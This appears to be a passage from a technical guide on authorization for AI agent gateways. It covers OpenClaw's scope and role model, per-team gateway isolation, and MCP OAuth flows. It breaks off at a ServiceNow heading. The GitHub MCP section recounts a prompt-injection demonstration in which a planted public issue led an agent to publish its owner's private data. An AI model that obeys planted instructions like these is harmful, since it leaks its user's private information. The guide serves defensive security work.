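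### Limits on queued work and child agents

A check before dispatch can't cover work that starts an hour later, so the gateway has to store the caller's limits with the queued work and apply them when that work runs. OpenClaw does this with the limits a role places on language models. Queued work and child agents must satisfy both the limit in force when the gateway accepted the work and the current limit. If an administrator withdraws a model, OpenClaw cancels active requests that use it and blocks later ones, while work with permitted models continues.

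Both limits are necessary. With only the original limit, a person could queue work before losing access and still benefit from it, and with only the current one, a later promotion would give old work powers that nobody had considered when accepting it. OpenClaw is stricter about scopes granted to a verified identity. If an administrator changes those grants, delegated work loses its authority and does not regain it when the grants are restored.

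When a person with session-only access has an agent start a hidden child agent, the child has that person's current authority and inherits any required sandbox. The permission covers only that child, so copying its session or run identifier into another request doesn't authorize that request to start anything.

OpenClaw doesn't apply the rule everywhere. Some automatic work, such as preparing incoming media, keeps the gateway's own authority. Codex, an outside coding agent that OpenClaw can run, also has a limited exception. If Codex has mixed input from several people, work may continue under the receiver's authority after one sender has lost access, because the gateway can't easily remove one person's contribution from a model's context once the model has read it.

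### How OpenClaw calculates effective scopes

The first limit carried with a request is the caller's set of effective scopes. To compute it, OpenClaw combines the device's scopes (D) with the identity's grants (G), then applies the header's cap (H) and the role's ceiling (R).

OpenClaw applies the cap and the ceiling last, so no later step can add scopes. If it instead applied the header to the device's scopes and then added the identity's grants, a grant could restore a scope that the header had removed.

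A plain intersection of scope names would give wrong answers, because some scopes imply others:

| Scope | Scopes it also satisfies |
|---|---|
| operator.admin | Every operator scope |
| operator.write | operator.read, operator.talk and both session scopes |
| operator.read | operator.sessions.read |
| operator.sessions.write | operator.sessions.read |

If expand(S) means a set of scopes together with everything they imply, the calculation is

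effective scopes = expand(D ∪ G) ∩ expand(H) ∩ expand(R)

Suppose an operator has approved a laptop for operator.write, its user has no identity grants, and the role allows operator.write. A proxy adds a header that lists only operator.read. Both sets are expanded to include the scopes they imply before they are intersected. The device set becomes operator.write, operator.read, operator.talk and both session scopes, and the header set becomes operator.read and operator.sessions.read. The two sets share operator.read and operator.sessions.read, and the role removes neither, so the user can read the gateway's status but can't send a message. Without the expansion, the sets would have no scope in common and the user would be locked out.

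The same rule can also leave a person with a scope that nobody listed. For example, someone with operator.sessions.write whose role allows only operator.read keeps operator.sessions.read, the one scope that both imply.

If OpenClaw adds a new operator scope in future, only callers that hold that exact scope or operator.admin will satisfy it. A new scope therefore doesn't silently extend an old credential unless that credential includes operator.admin.

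### Authority may shrink along a chain of calls, but not grow

Let A₀ be the caller's effective scopes, expanded, and Nₖ the scopes that the kth internal call needs. The call should run with

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Nₖ

and fail if Aₖ doesn't cover Nₖ. Each set is then contained in the one before it. The February repair to agents' tools gave each call Nₖ and left out Aₖ₋₁, so it limited the damage from a faulty tool but not what a limited caller could obtain. The plugin routes used a constant in place of Aₖ₋₁, and the webhook runs used the owner's authority.

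The rule needs an exception for a program's own work. Hardy's compiler legitimately wrote usage statistics that its users couldn't write, and a gateway has to record transcripts whatever scopes the sender holds. Code can safely use its own authority where the caller has no influence over the target. Someone who holds an extra scope can also legitimately grant it to a caller, as when an administrator approves a device for more access. The gateway should record that grant as a new decision by a person.

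### Tests that would detect a breach

OpenClaw's classification tests would not have caught any of the five cases, because the methods had suitable scopes and the callers gained more authority after the scope check. To catch such cases, a test has to follow the request past that check.

The simplest way to test a known sensitive operation is with a pair of tests on each route. The second report on /allowlist recommends testing that a caller with operator.write fails and that a caller with operator.admin succeeds, for both places where the command stores its changes. The successful case shows that the first caller failed for lack of authority, not because the test was broken. The test that expects a failure should also compare the stored settings before and after, since a command could write to disk and then return an error.

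Pairs of this kind protect only the routes that someone has thought of. The reset flaw survived its second fix because that fix covered only the agent method, and chat.send was a separate route to the same effect. Developers could instead list every route to an effect and test that each one refuses the same callers as the direct method.

A more general test checks the rule itself. In outline:

```text
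for each set of scopes S that a caller can hold:
    for each entry point that accepts S:
        send a request that causes internal calls
        for each internal call:
            check that its scopes are within expand(S)
```

The test's entry points have to include plugin routes and webhooks as well as the gateway's methods. With S set to operator.read, the test would have failed on the plugin routes when they granted operator.admin and again when they granted operator.write. The test needs a list of exceptions for the gateway's own work, and reviewers should treat each addition to that list as a grant of authority.

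The test can't inspect a separate process, so it would have missed the webhook flaw. To catch that flaw, the test should try an owner-only tool with the token that the gateway gives the new process. For queued work, a test should queue a job, remove the caller's permission, and check that the job can't use that permission. It should then restore the permission and check that the old job stays blocked while a new request succeeds.

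There are too many combinations of scopes, routes and arguments to realistically test them all, and a test covers only the paths its author can trigger. It is therefore worth having a check in the code that performs the few operations that change configuration, create jobs or grant access, even if every known route to them already has one.

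## Team roles and separate gateways in OpenClaw

A company whose employees share an OpenClaw gateway can give each person a role that limits what they may do inside it, or run a complete gateway for each group. Roles take less work and let people share conversations, but OpenClaw supports only separate gateways for groups that don't trust one another.

### What a role limits

A role applies to a person whom a trusted component has identified, such as a login proxy or the private-network service Tailscale. Roles are optional, and OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* lists them among that release's improvements. An administrator defines a role mainly through four settings, which OpenClaw describes in its documentation:

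- sessions.others sets access to sessions that other people created. The person may see none of them, view them, suggest messages in them or write in them.
- agents lists the agents with which the person may start sessions or run work.
- scopes is the ceiling on the person's effective scopes.
- sandbox decides whether every new session the person creates must run in a sandbox.

People always own the sessions they create, and being a member of a session can raise someone's access to it. If a person's role hides other people's sessions entirely, they also can't see the gateway's total usage cost, because the total could include spending in hidden sessions.

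An administrator can assign a role directly or map it to a GitHub login before the person first signs in. Everyone else gets the default role, which every gateway with roles must have. For hardened installations, OpenClaw recommends a default role that denies everything.

According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, assigning someone a lower role stops their running work in every session, while editing the role's definition takes effect only from their next message. An administrator who has to lock someone out quickly should therefore assign them a lower role.

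### The guest and maintainer roles

OpenClaw gives an example with two roles that use the same agent, roboclaw:

| Setting | Maintainer | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's sessions | Write | View |
| Agents | roboclaw | roboclaw |
| Scope ceiling | operator.read, operator.write, operator.approvals | operator.sessions.read, operator.sessions.write |
| New sessions | Follow the agent's sandbox setting | Always sandboxed |

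When a guest starts a session, and before the agent does anything, the gateway records who created the session and that it needs a sandbox. The agent's commands and file tools then run in that guest's sandbox. Each guest has a separate sandbox, which is used for all of their sessions.

The agent may also have a workspace that its sessions share. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* explains that guests get at most a read-only view of it, even if the operator has made it writable. They keep their own files in a separate workspace. If guests could write to the shared workspace, one guest could leave a file there for another guest's agent to read and act on. A read-only view still exposes everything in the shared workspace, but by default a sandboxed session can't see it.

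A maintainer who uses roboclaw can run commands directly on the gateway's computer if the agent's own sandbox setting is off. The maintainer can also join a guest's session, but that session must always run in its sandbox, even after it is shared or the guest is promoted. A guest can't start work in a maintainer's unsandboxed session, even when invited.

If the sandbox software isn't working, the guest's session fails. This is inconvenient, but running the session on the host instead would give the guest access to the gateway's computer.

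The guest ceiling leaves out operator.write, so a guest can't use the tool-invocation endpoint. Maintainers can use the endpoint and approve commands, but they can't change the configuration or pair devices.

The example also makes guest the default role, so anyone who gets through the proxy without an assigned role can read other people's shared conversations. That may suit an open-source project, but a company should probably start with a default role that grants no access.

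### Why roles rule out reusable device tokens

A paired device normally receives a token that it can use each time it reconnects. On a gateway with roles, people who log in don't receive these tokens, because a device token isn't tied to a person.

The gateway rejects device tokens from operator clients that connect without a verified identity. Suppose a maintainer's laptop has a device token with operator.write, and an administrator later makes the maintainer a guest. If the gateway accepted the token alone, it couldn't look up the maintainer's new role, and the laptop would keep operator.write.

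The rule affects the office dashboard too. Pairing it as a device with only operator.sessions.read works on a gateway without roles, but the gateway will refuse that credential once the company configures them. The dashboard then has to connect through the proxy under its own identity, with a suitable role:

```json5
{
  gateway: {
    roles: {
      default: "blocked",
      definitions: {
        blocked: {
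          sessions: { others: "none" },
          agents: [],
          scopes: [],
        },
        dashboard: {
          sessions: { others: "view" },
          agents: [],
          scopes: ["operator.sessions.read"],
        },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

An administrator assigns the dashboard role to the dashboard's identity, and anyone without an assigned role gets no access. Roles don't restrict the shared token, so it is not a safe substitute for that identity.

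### What people with roles still share

People who use the same agent share its authority, even if their roles differ. If roboclaw can send email from the company's account, a guest may be able to have it send a message unless the tool policy prevents this. The sandbox covers commands and files, so it doesn't stop the agent from sending email through another tool.

The "view" setting exposes complete transcripts, including tool output, from every agent. The role's agent list limits which agents a person can run, but not which sessions they can read. A guest restricted to roboclaw could therefore read figures that a finance agent retrieved in a shared session.

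OpenClaw lets a session's creator publish it through a public link that people can open without signing in. The public version leaves out the text of tool results, the agent's reasoning and file downloads, so a guest with "view" access can see more of the conversation than someone who only has the link.

People can hide a session from colleagues by making it a draft, although administrators can still see it. OpenClaw describes drafts as "a coordination feature, not a security boundary". A newer role setting, "invited", lets a session's creator or an administrator admit people one at a time by mentioning them in a message. This seems better than "view" for a team that shares only some of its work.

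Everyone with the operator.read scope, which includes maintainers but not guests, can see shared diagnostics. The audit methods ignore the role's session setting, so someone whose role hides all of a colleague's conversations can still look up records of that colleague's agent runs. The operator.read scope also lets people see when others are online and what time zone they report.

Everyone with operator.write can also use gateway-wide operations, such as invoking tools and relaying ordinary commands to paired machines. According to OpenClaw, session limits don't isolate people with this scope from one another. Someone whose role includes operator.write but no access to other people's sessions could still send a command to a laptop that a colleague had paired.

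### Work that runs outside a required sandbox

A required sandbox contains the session's command and file tools. OpenClaw lists other paths that an operator must deal with before admitting people they wouldn't trust on the gateway's computer:

| Path | Why the sandbox doesn't contain it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code Mode, in which the agent runs pieces of code | The default node executor runs the code inside the gateway process | Use the QuickJS executor |
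| Command-line agents such as Claude CLI | They run their own tools on the gateway's computer | Exclude them through the role's model policy |
| Some cloud workers | They receive the agent's shared GitHub identity, even if the operator has kept it out of sandboxes | Keep restricted people off those workers |
| Publishing to GitHub through the gateway | It uses a shared account, and a pull request can start automated workflows | Review what those workflows can run |

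Code Mode is the most worrying of these because the gateway process can access everyone's sessions and credentials. An operator who sets sandbox to "required" and checks nothing else could leave that path open.

The GitHub path is less direct. A guest can publish ordinary changes from their own session but needs operator.write to change a workflow's definition. However, workflows often run a project's tests, so a guest who can edit a test may be able to choose code that GitHub runs. The GitHub project needs its own limits on what workflows can do for guests' pull requests.

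### Why the maintainers call roles guardrails

OpenClaw describes named roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". A tenant is a person or organisation whose data a shared system must keep from its other users. One gateway can't guarantee that separation, because a single process holds everyone's transcripts and credentials and enforces every role. If one route fails to apply a role, a user with that role may reach other people's work.

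Roles have also had a flaw similar to the ones that let limited callers gain authority inside the gateway. The release that introduced roles lists a fix that makes tools.invoke, the gateway's method for calling tools, carry the caller's role authority.

Credentials are another reason to use separate gateways. Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* reports 14 secrets in one gateway with 15 agents. The work agents could see the token for a personal Telegram bot, and the consulting agents could potentially read a key for personal notes. Assigning roles to people would not have removed those secrets from the shared process.

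United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* (2026) is harsher, calling the single-user design a security failure when a whole organisation uses it. The article appears to predate named roles, which have since made a shared gateway considerably safer. Required sandboxes in particular are stricter than the word "guardrail" suggests, because the session's creator can't remove the requirement and a fault doesn't disable it.

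For people who already trust each other, roles are a large improvement over a shared token. They limit the damage from a mistake or a prompt injection, and an administrator can remove one person without affecting the others. Roles are a poor way to keep payroll records from other employees, because OpenClaw by design shares much of what a role doesn't cover.

### A complete gateway for each group

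OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* recommends separate installations for groups that don't trust each other. Fleet, an experimental set of OpenClaw commands, creates and manages these installations, called cells, on one computer.

A cell is a full gateway process in its own container, an isolated environment that shares the host computer's operating-system kernel. By default, OpenClaw limits each cell to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes, so a runaway agent in one cell is less likely to slow down the others. Fleet also removes all the container's Linux capabilities, which are system privileges, and stops programs inside the container from gaining new ones.

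Each cell keeps its configuration, sessions, credentials and workspaces in its own directory on the host. The keys that encrypt stored logins are in a second directory, so someone who copies only the first doesn't get the keys. Each cell also has its own messaging accounts and a random gateway token of 32 hexadecimal characters, which Fleet prints once when it creates the cell.

Every cell has its own network bridge, a virtual network that prevents containers from contacting each other directly. Fleet exposes the gateway only on the host's loopback address, which other computers can't reach. If a team needs remote access, the operator has to add a proxy, an SSH tunnel or a private network in front of it.

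The bridge doesn't restrict outgoing traffic, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction can still send its own team's data to the internet. With Podman, one of the two container systems Fleet supports, an operator can block all outgoing connections, but a cell that uses a hosted model would then lose access to it. With Docker, OpenClaw advises using the host's firewall.

Some operators go further and isolate each user. Trilogy AI's *From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes a platform on Amazon's cloud that gives every user their own container, storage volume, secrets and web address. It claims that one user's leaked keys affect nobody else, which is true as long as no two users have keys to the same outside account.

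### Containers, virtual machines and separate hosts

OpenClaw ranks the options for separation in three levels. The lowest, a standard Fleet cell, suits groups that distrust each other but all trust the person who runs the host. Its main weakness is that the containers share a kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape from one container and reach the rest.

The next level puts a stronger barrier between the container and the kernel. An operator can use gVisor, which handles most of a container's system calls itself, or Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. The operator has to set these up in Docker or Podman, because Fleet has no option for them.

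Neither level protects a team from the host's administrator, who can read each cell's files, open a shell inside its container, replace its software and use Docker or Podman to display its gateway token. Keeping encryption keys in a separate directory doesn't help, because the administrator can read that directory too. OpenClaw states that Fleet is not meant to resist a compromised host.

The top level is for groups that don't trust the same administrator. Each group gets its own virtual machine or physical computer, and a different person controls the software that runs each group's containers. Separate virtual machines aren't enough if one administrator controls them all. For example, a payroll team can't keep salaries hidden from the IT staff by using a cell on a server that IT manages.

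Each gateway is still one trust boundary even when the gateways run on separate computers, so two payroll clerks who share a gateway are no better separated from each other than before.

### One leaked token and three teams

Suppose the company has sales, engineering and payroll teams, each with three clients that hold a gateway token. One sales client leaks its token to a thief who can reach the gateway. The table compares a single shared gateway with a separate gateway for each team. The middle column covers a company that uses roles, where the thief has stolen a guest's login instead of a token.

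| What the thief can reach | One gateway, shared token | One gateway, guest's login | Three gateways, sales token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | All three teams | Shared sessions of all three teams | Sales only |
| Agents | All | roboclaw, with commands in a sandbox | Sales agents |
| Configuration | Yes | No | Sales gateway only |
| Outside accounts | All those the gateway uses | Those roboclaw can use for a guest | Those the sales gateway uses |
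| Who needs a new gateway credential | All nine clients | The guest | The three sales clients |

Roles work well except for transcripts, because a guest's login exposes transcripts from more teams than the sales token does. The company could reduce that exposure by changing "view" to "none", but guests would then lose access to the shared conversations that may have been why it used one gateway.

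A leak is just as likely with separate gateways, since each of the nine clients still holds a copy of a token. If each client has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. With a single gateway, the payroll team bears that whole risk, because a leak from any of the nine clients exposes it. With three gateways, only a leak from one of payroll's own three clients does, so its risk falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%.

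This calculation assumes the gateways share nothing else. If all three use the same GitHub account, someone who controls the sales gateway may be able to reach engineering's code through that account. They may also be able to reach payroll if someone has pasted a payroll password into a sales conversation.

Recovery is also simpler with a separate gateway. OpenClaw can restore one cell from a backup, which replaces that team's state and issues a new gateway token. If the backup was made before the theft, this should also remove any devices or scheduled jobs the thief added. The company still has to replace the sales team's passwords and keys for outside services.

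### What separation costs

*ADR-002* (2026), a design record for a system that runs OpenClaw on Kubernetes, chooses one gateway per tenant. It notes that each gateway uses resources even when few people need it, that someone has to manage a growing number of gateways, and that company-wide statistics have to come from several places. The project accepted these drawbacks because a failure would affect only one tenant and each tenant's policy would run separately.

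Under Fleet's default limits, three cells could use up to 6 GB of memory and six processors. For most companies, the staff time spent setting up model accounts, messaging accounts and tool rules three times will matter more. Fleet has no shared message router, so the teams can't all receive messages through a single WhatsApp account.

Upgrades also happen one cell at a time. Fleet starts the new version and restores the old one if the gateway doesn't respond correctly within about a minute. The company can therefore try an upgrade on the sales gateway before touching payroll's. If it forgets to upgrade a cell, that cell keeps every flaw that later versions fixed. Fleet's audit command checks all the cells for problems such as weak file permissions, but the listed checks don't include outdated software. The operator has to stop a cell before backing it up.

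These drawbacks tempt people to share credentials again. A manager who works with all three teams needs three logins, and a weekly report on all three needs access to three gateways. The easiest solution is a script that holds all three tokens, but anyone who steals them gets the same access that a single shared gateway would have given. OpenClaw warns operators not to make up for Fleet's missing features by sharing a gateway or its credentials between tenants.

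A small program like the one for the office dashboard would avoid this. The company could run one per team, each holding only that team's credential and sending out only the figures the weekly report needs.

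## Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

An OpenClaw gateway checks its callers, but it also calls other services. When an agent uses a tool on an outside server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that server has to decide what the agent's credential allows. Anthropic introduced the protocol and, according to Model Context Protocol's blog, donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The newest revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. Its announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

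Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server that accepts requests from anyone can still conform to the protocol. Its rules apply to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that the client starts on its own computer usually takes credentials from its environment, and its access is limited to what those credentials allow.

For servers that check callers, MCP uses OAuth, which replaces passwords with limited tokens. The MCP client, such as an assistant, asks for access on the user's behalf. An authorization server obtains the user's consent and issues a token, which the MCP server checks before running a tool. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment has more parties than a user and an application, and that they may belong to different organizations.

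### From a refused call to a result

Suppose an employee asks an assistant for tomorrow's entries in the company calendar, which has its own MCP server. The assistant's first request has no token, so the server rejects it with status 401 and a header that gives the address of a metadata document. The header should also list the scopes that the call needs, in this case `events:read`.

The metadata document identifies the authorization server for the calendar. The client then fetches a second document from the authorization server, which lists the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens. This discovery process lets an assistant connect to a server that the assistant's developers have never heard of, but it makes the client follow addresses from an unknown source. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious MCP server could use these addresses to send the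 client to private machines on the client's own network, and recommends that clients block requests to private addresses.

The client also needs an identifier that the authorization server recognises. The preferred method is to publish a description of the client at a web address and use that address as the identifier. An older method, dynamic client registration, lets any client register itself on request. The July revision deprecates this older method but keeps it for compatibility.

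Next, the client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The request lists the scopes and identifies the calendar's MCP server in a field called resource. It also contains a value derived from a secret that the client keeps. If the employee consents, the browser returns to the client with a short code. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

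Before exchanging an authorization code for a token, the client should confirm which authorization server the code came from. Otherwise a malicious server could trick the client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one. The July revision requires clients to check the authorization server's identifier when the response includes one, but it only recommends that servers include it. If a server neither sends the identifier nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check.

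The assistant now repeats its original call with the token. The calendar server checks that the token is valid and unexpired, and that the authorization server issued it for use with the calendar server, which makes the calendar server the token's audience. It then checks that the token's scopes cover the call and returns the entries. The client has to send the token with every later request too, so the server can check each one.

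If the employee then asks the assistant to add a meeting, events:read is not enough. The server should refuse with an error that lists what is missing:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="events:write"
```

The client can respond with step-up authorization, in which it asks the user to approve more scopes, obtains a new token and retries the call. The error should list every scope the operation requires, so that the user does not have to return to the consent page for each missing one. The server may determine these scopes from the call's arguments, as OpenClaw does for some methods. The client should stop retrying after a few failed attempts. Step-up authorization is a considerable improvement on the bare missing-scope error that DAO got from OpenClaw.

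### Scopes that accumulate

When the client steps up, it should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones. The new token replaces the old one, so a client that asked only for events:write might lose the ability to read. If S₀ is the first set of scopes and Cₖ the set in the kth error, then after n step-ups the client requests

Sₙ = S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

This set can grow but not shrink. An assistant that needed to delete an event once in March may still be able to delete events in June, and so may anyone who steals its token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, but a client with a refresh token can usually obtain a replacement with the same scopes without asking the user.

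The step-up flow has no step for the client to give scopes back. A client could keep a read-only token for ordinary use, request a separate token for each risky operation, and discard that token afterward. That would be closer to least privilege, but the user would see more consent pages.

### Why a token should work at only one server

Suppose the company's authorization server issues tokens for both the calendar and a payroll service. If payroll accepts any genuine token from that authorization server, whoever controls a compromised calendar server can collect employees' tokens and use them to access payroll. Scopes may not prevent this, since both services could have a scope called `read`. Payroll must also check each token's audience, which identifies the service the token was issued for. The specification requires every MCP server to reject tokens issued for another service.

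The client's resource field is meant to make the token's audience explicit, and clients must send it even if the authorization server doesn't support it. An authorization server that ignores the field may issue a token with no usable audience. The MCP server must then find another way to verify that the token was intended for it, or refuse the token.

The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token on to another service. A developer might want to do this if the calendar server is only a thin layer over a commercial calendar provider. Forwarding the employee's token would save the developer from storing any credentials, and the provider would apply the employee's own permissions.

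A client with a token that works at the provider can skip the MCP server, along with any rate limits, validation or monitoring there. The MCP server may be unable to read the provider's token, in which case it can't tell its clients apart. The provider's logs may show requests as coming from the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token without proper checks, an attacker who compromises one can use the token at the others.

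The calendar server should instead act as a separate OAuth client and obtain its own token from the provider. This keeps the two trust boundaries separate, but the server can become a confused deputy because it now holds its own authority.

*Security Best Practices* describes one way this happens. An MCP server uses a single client identifier with the provider for every assistant. An employee approves access once, and the provider records that consent in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers a client with the MCP server and persuades the employee to open a link. Because the employee has already approved the shared identifier, the provider skips its consent page. The MCP server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker, who can then use the employee's calendar.

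The vulnerable server does not check that the user has consented to each client. The MCP server must record which clients each user has approved, check that record before sending a user to the provider, and show its own consent page for a new client. That page must identify the client, the scopes and the address that will receive the authorization code. The attack also depends on dynamic client registration, so servers that drop this deprecated method prevent attacks through it.

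### Protocol sessions and the handles that replaced them

Earlier revisions of MCP, up to that of 25 November 2025, let a server assign a session identifier, which the client then sent back in the Mcp-Session-Id header. Much like an OpenClaw session key, the identifier connected a request to earlier ones but didn't prove who sent the request. A server that treated it as authentication would accept requests from anyone who found it in a log, perhaps even after the real user's token had expired.

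Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July revision removed protocol sessions and their header. The main reason was scale rather than security. Without sessions, any copy of a server can answer any request, and operators don't need shared storage. Servers that support older clients may still have to handle the old session identifiers safely.

Some tools still need to keep state between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The server now creates a handle for that state and returns it in a tool result, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the handle is visible to the model, which can use it with several tools.

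Because of that visibility, a handle in a tool result can end up in the agent's transcript, where anyone who can read the session's history may find it. A prompt injection could also make the agent send a different handle from the one it received. MCP servers must therefore not treat possession of a handle as authentication.

*Security Best Practices* recommends using random handles that expire and storing each user's state under a combination of user ID and handle. The user ID has to come from the verified token. If an attacker presents someone else's handle with their own token, the server looks under the attacker's ID and finds nothing. Building this object check into how the server stores data makes developers less likely to forget it when they add a tool.

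The July revision also requires clients to repeat the method and tool name in HTTP headers, so that a gateway in front of the server can authorize a call without reading its body. A server behind such a gateway needs to reject every request whose headers don't match its body, because a caller could otherwise name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The specification defines a HeaderMismatch error for these requests.

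### How an agent published private GitHub data

An agent can pass all these checks and still do harm. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes their test account, which had several private repositories and one public repository containing a simple Pacman game. They connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus.

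Anyone can file an issue on a public GitHub repository, and the researchers filed one that contained a prompt injection. The repository's owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the owner's private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. The pull request revealed the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

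The owner was entitled to do everything the agent did, and the attack didn't require a stolen or misdirected token, so an audience check would have passed. Scopes would have helped only if they had removed the agent's access to private repositories or its ability to write to public ones, but a developer who uses an agent for both kinds of work needs both permissions. The leak came from combining these permissions in one task, which a server can't detect if it checks each call separately using only a list of scopes.

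A credential limited to the Pacman repository would have been the most direct remedy, since the request concerned nothing else. For agents that need several repositories, Invariant Labs proposes a rule that compares the owner and repository in successive calls and blocks the use of a second repository in the same session. The rule would have stopped the agent before it read the private data, but it would also stop someone from copying a fix between two of their own projects. It covers only repository tools, so an agent that could send email might still leak a private repository by email.

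Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem on its server, because the fault lay in how the agent combined trusted tools with untrusted text. The company promotes its own software for enforcing such rules, but the argument is mostly sound, though GitHub's later work suggests that server changes can still help. In December, GitHub (2025) announced a lockdown mode for the MCP server and content filtering to protect against prompt injection. According to GitHub's documentation, lockdown mode in public repositories shows the agent only issues, comments and other items from people with permission to push changes.

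Lockdown mode would have hidden the planted issue if an outsider had filed it. It would also hide all genuine bug reports from outsiders, which are an obvious reason to point an agent at a public project's issues. The setting is much better suited to developers who want help with the code than to those who want help handling reports from the public.

As a further safeguard, Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. The researchers report, without giving figures, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Their demonstration shows that the attack was possible with a leading model of the time, but not how often it would succeed against newer ones.

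### How Asana exposed data between customers

Asana, which sells project management software, had a simpler failure on its own MCP server. It released the server on 1 May 2025, apparently with a bug that could let users see information from other customers' accounts. The security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's message to customers, reports that Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and fixed the code. Asana told affected customers on 16 June.

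IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces status updates that described the outage as maintenance until 16 June, when they first mentioned a bug. The server returned the next day. Lyons reports in The Register that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana said the exposure was not the result of an attack, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another customer's data.

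Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, so its exact cause isn't public, but an object check should have prevented the exposure. On a shared service, that check has to include whether the project or task belongs to the right customer. A scope for reading tasks can't replace it, and an audience check wouldn't have helped either, because a legitimate user's token was intended for Asana's server.

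*Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further authorization on the server as a common mistake. This mistake has worse consequences on a hosted service than on one company's gateway. If an OpenClaw gateway omits an object check, a colleague may read a transcript, but in Asana's case the reader could have worked for a competitor.

Narrow permissions could still have reduced the damage. UpGuard says the exposed material was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other objects within an MCP user's permissions. A customer with one MCP user, who could open only two projects, would have had much less at risk than a customer whose administrator had connected an assistant. Asana offered affected customers a list of the users whose data others might have read, and logs to help them investigate.

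### Broad access and too many prompts

According to Asana's documentation, the second version of its MCP server follows the protocol's advice on token audiences. A token for an MCP app works only with the MCP server, not with Asana's ordinary API, and expires after an hour. But Asana has no scopes for MCP apps, and each authorization covers every available tool, including tools that Asana adds later. Someone who connects an assistant to summarise their tasks may therefore also let it change them.

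Asana limits the assistant to what its user can already do. That prevents the assistant from gaining authority over the user's colleagues, but leaves it with all of the user's authority. The GitHub demonstration is a good reason to give an agent less authority than its user has, since the attacker needed only the owner's rights.

Finer scopes can also mean more consent pages. Suppose the calendar server has six tools, for listing, searching, reading, creating, changing and deleting events. If each tool has its own scope and the server requests only what each call needs, an employee who eventually uses all six sees six consent pages. With one scope for reading and another for writing, the employee sees two, but agreeing to add a meeting also lets the assistant delete every meeting in the calendar. A reasonable compromise is to put deletion in a third scope, because people need it less often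 and a mistake is harder to reverse.

*Security Best Practices* recommends a similar compromise for step-up errors. The server can request only the scopes a call requires, add related scopes that people commonly use together, or add every scope the client will probably need soon. The compromise is the second option, which grants some authority the call doesn't need in return for fewer interruptions. The document also warns that users may decline a consent page that lists too many scopes.

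One of the protocol's defaults works against this advice. If the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's metadata. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user should decide. But most users know even less about a server's scopes than the client's developers do. The default is safe only if the server's operator follows the accompanying advice to publish a minimal list. An operator who neglected to list scopes in the refusal may well have neglected to do this too.

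Client support for step-up authorization has also been uneven. WunderGraph, which sells software for connecting APIs, gave each tool on its server a separate scope and tried the official TypeScript example client. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* reports that step-up was not the solved problem the company had assumed. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor offered no way to approve an additional scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and consent again. These are individual reports, and developers may have fixed the problems since, but they explain why a server's operator might request every scope at the start.

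GitHub's MCP server handles missing scopes differently depending on the type of credential. GitHub (2026) announced OAuth scope filtering in January, and Glama's copy of the documentation, *PAT Scope Filtering*, explains the difference. For a personal access token, which a user creates in advance with fixed scopes, the server hides tools that the token can't use. For an OAuth login, it shows all the tools and requests another scope when the agent first needs one. Hiding tools avoids pointless calls and prompts, while requesting scopes later lets people start with fewer permissions.

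Step-up authorization also requires someone to be there to consent. The company's scheduler runs before anyone arrives at the office, so a request for more scope would stop the job until a person approved it. The specification lets clients that act on their own behalf, rather than a user's, abort the request immediately. The company should give such a client its one read-only scope in advance and treat any later request for more scope as a fault to investigate.

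Companies can replace many of the prompts their employees see with a central decision. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in 2026, lets an organization provide access to MCP servers through its login system, so employees are connected when they first log in and don't have to approve each server. An administrator is probably better placed than a hurried employee to judge what a server needs, but a mistake in the central setting gives every employee's assistant the same excess authority. The administrator should therefore start with read-only access. Research on giving agents smaller sets of permissions for each task may eventually allow more precise settings.

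## Access failures on two hosted platforms: ServiceNow and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

A company that rents an agent platform leaves much of its access control to the vendor, including default settings that few customers inspect. In autumn 2025, researchers reported serious faults in the defaults of two platforms. ServiceNow's platform let an outsider act as any user whose email address they knew. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore identified each agent correctly, but a setup tool gave every agent access to the other agents in the same account.

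### How ServiceNow identified people in a chat

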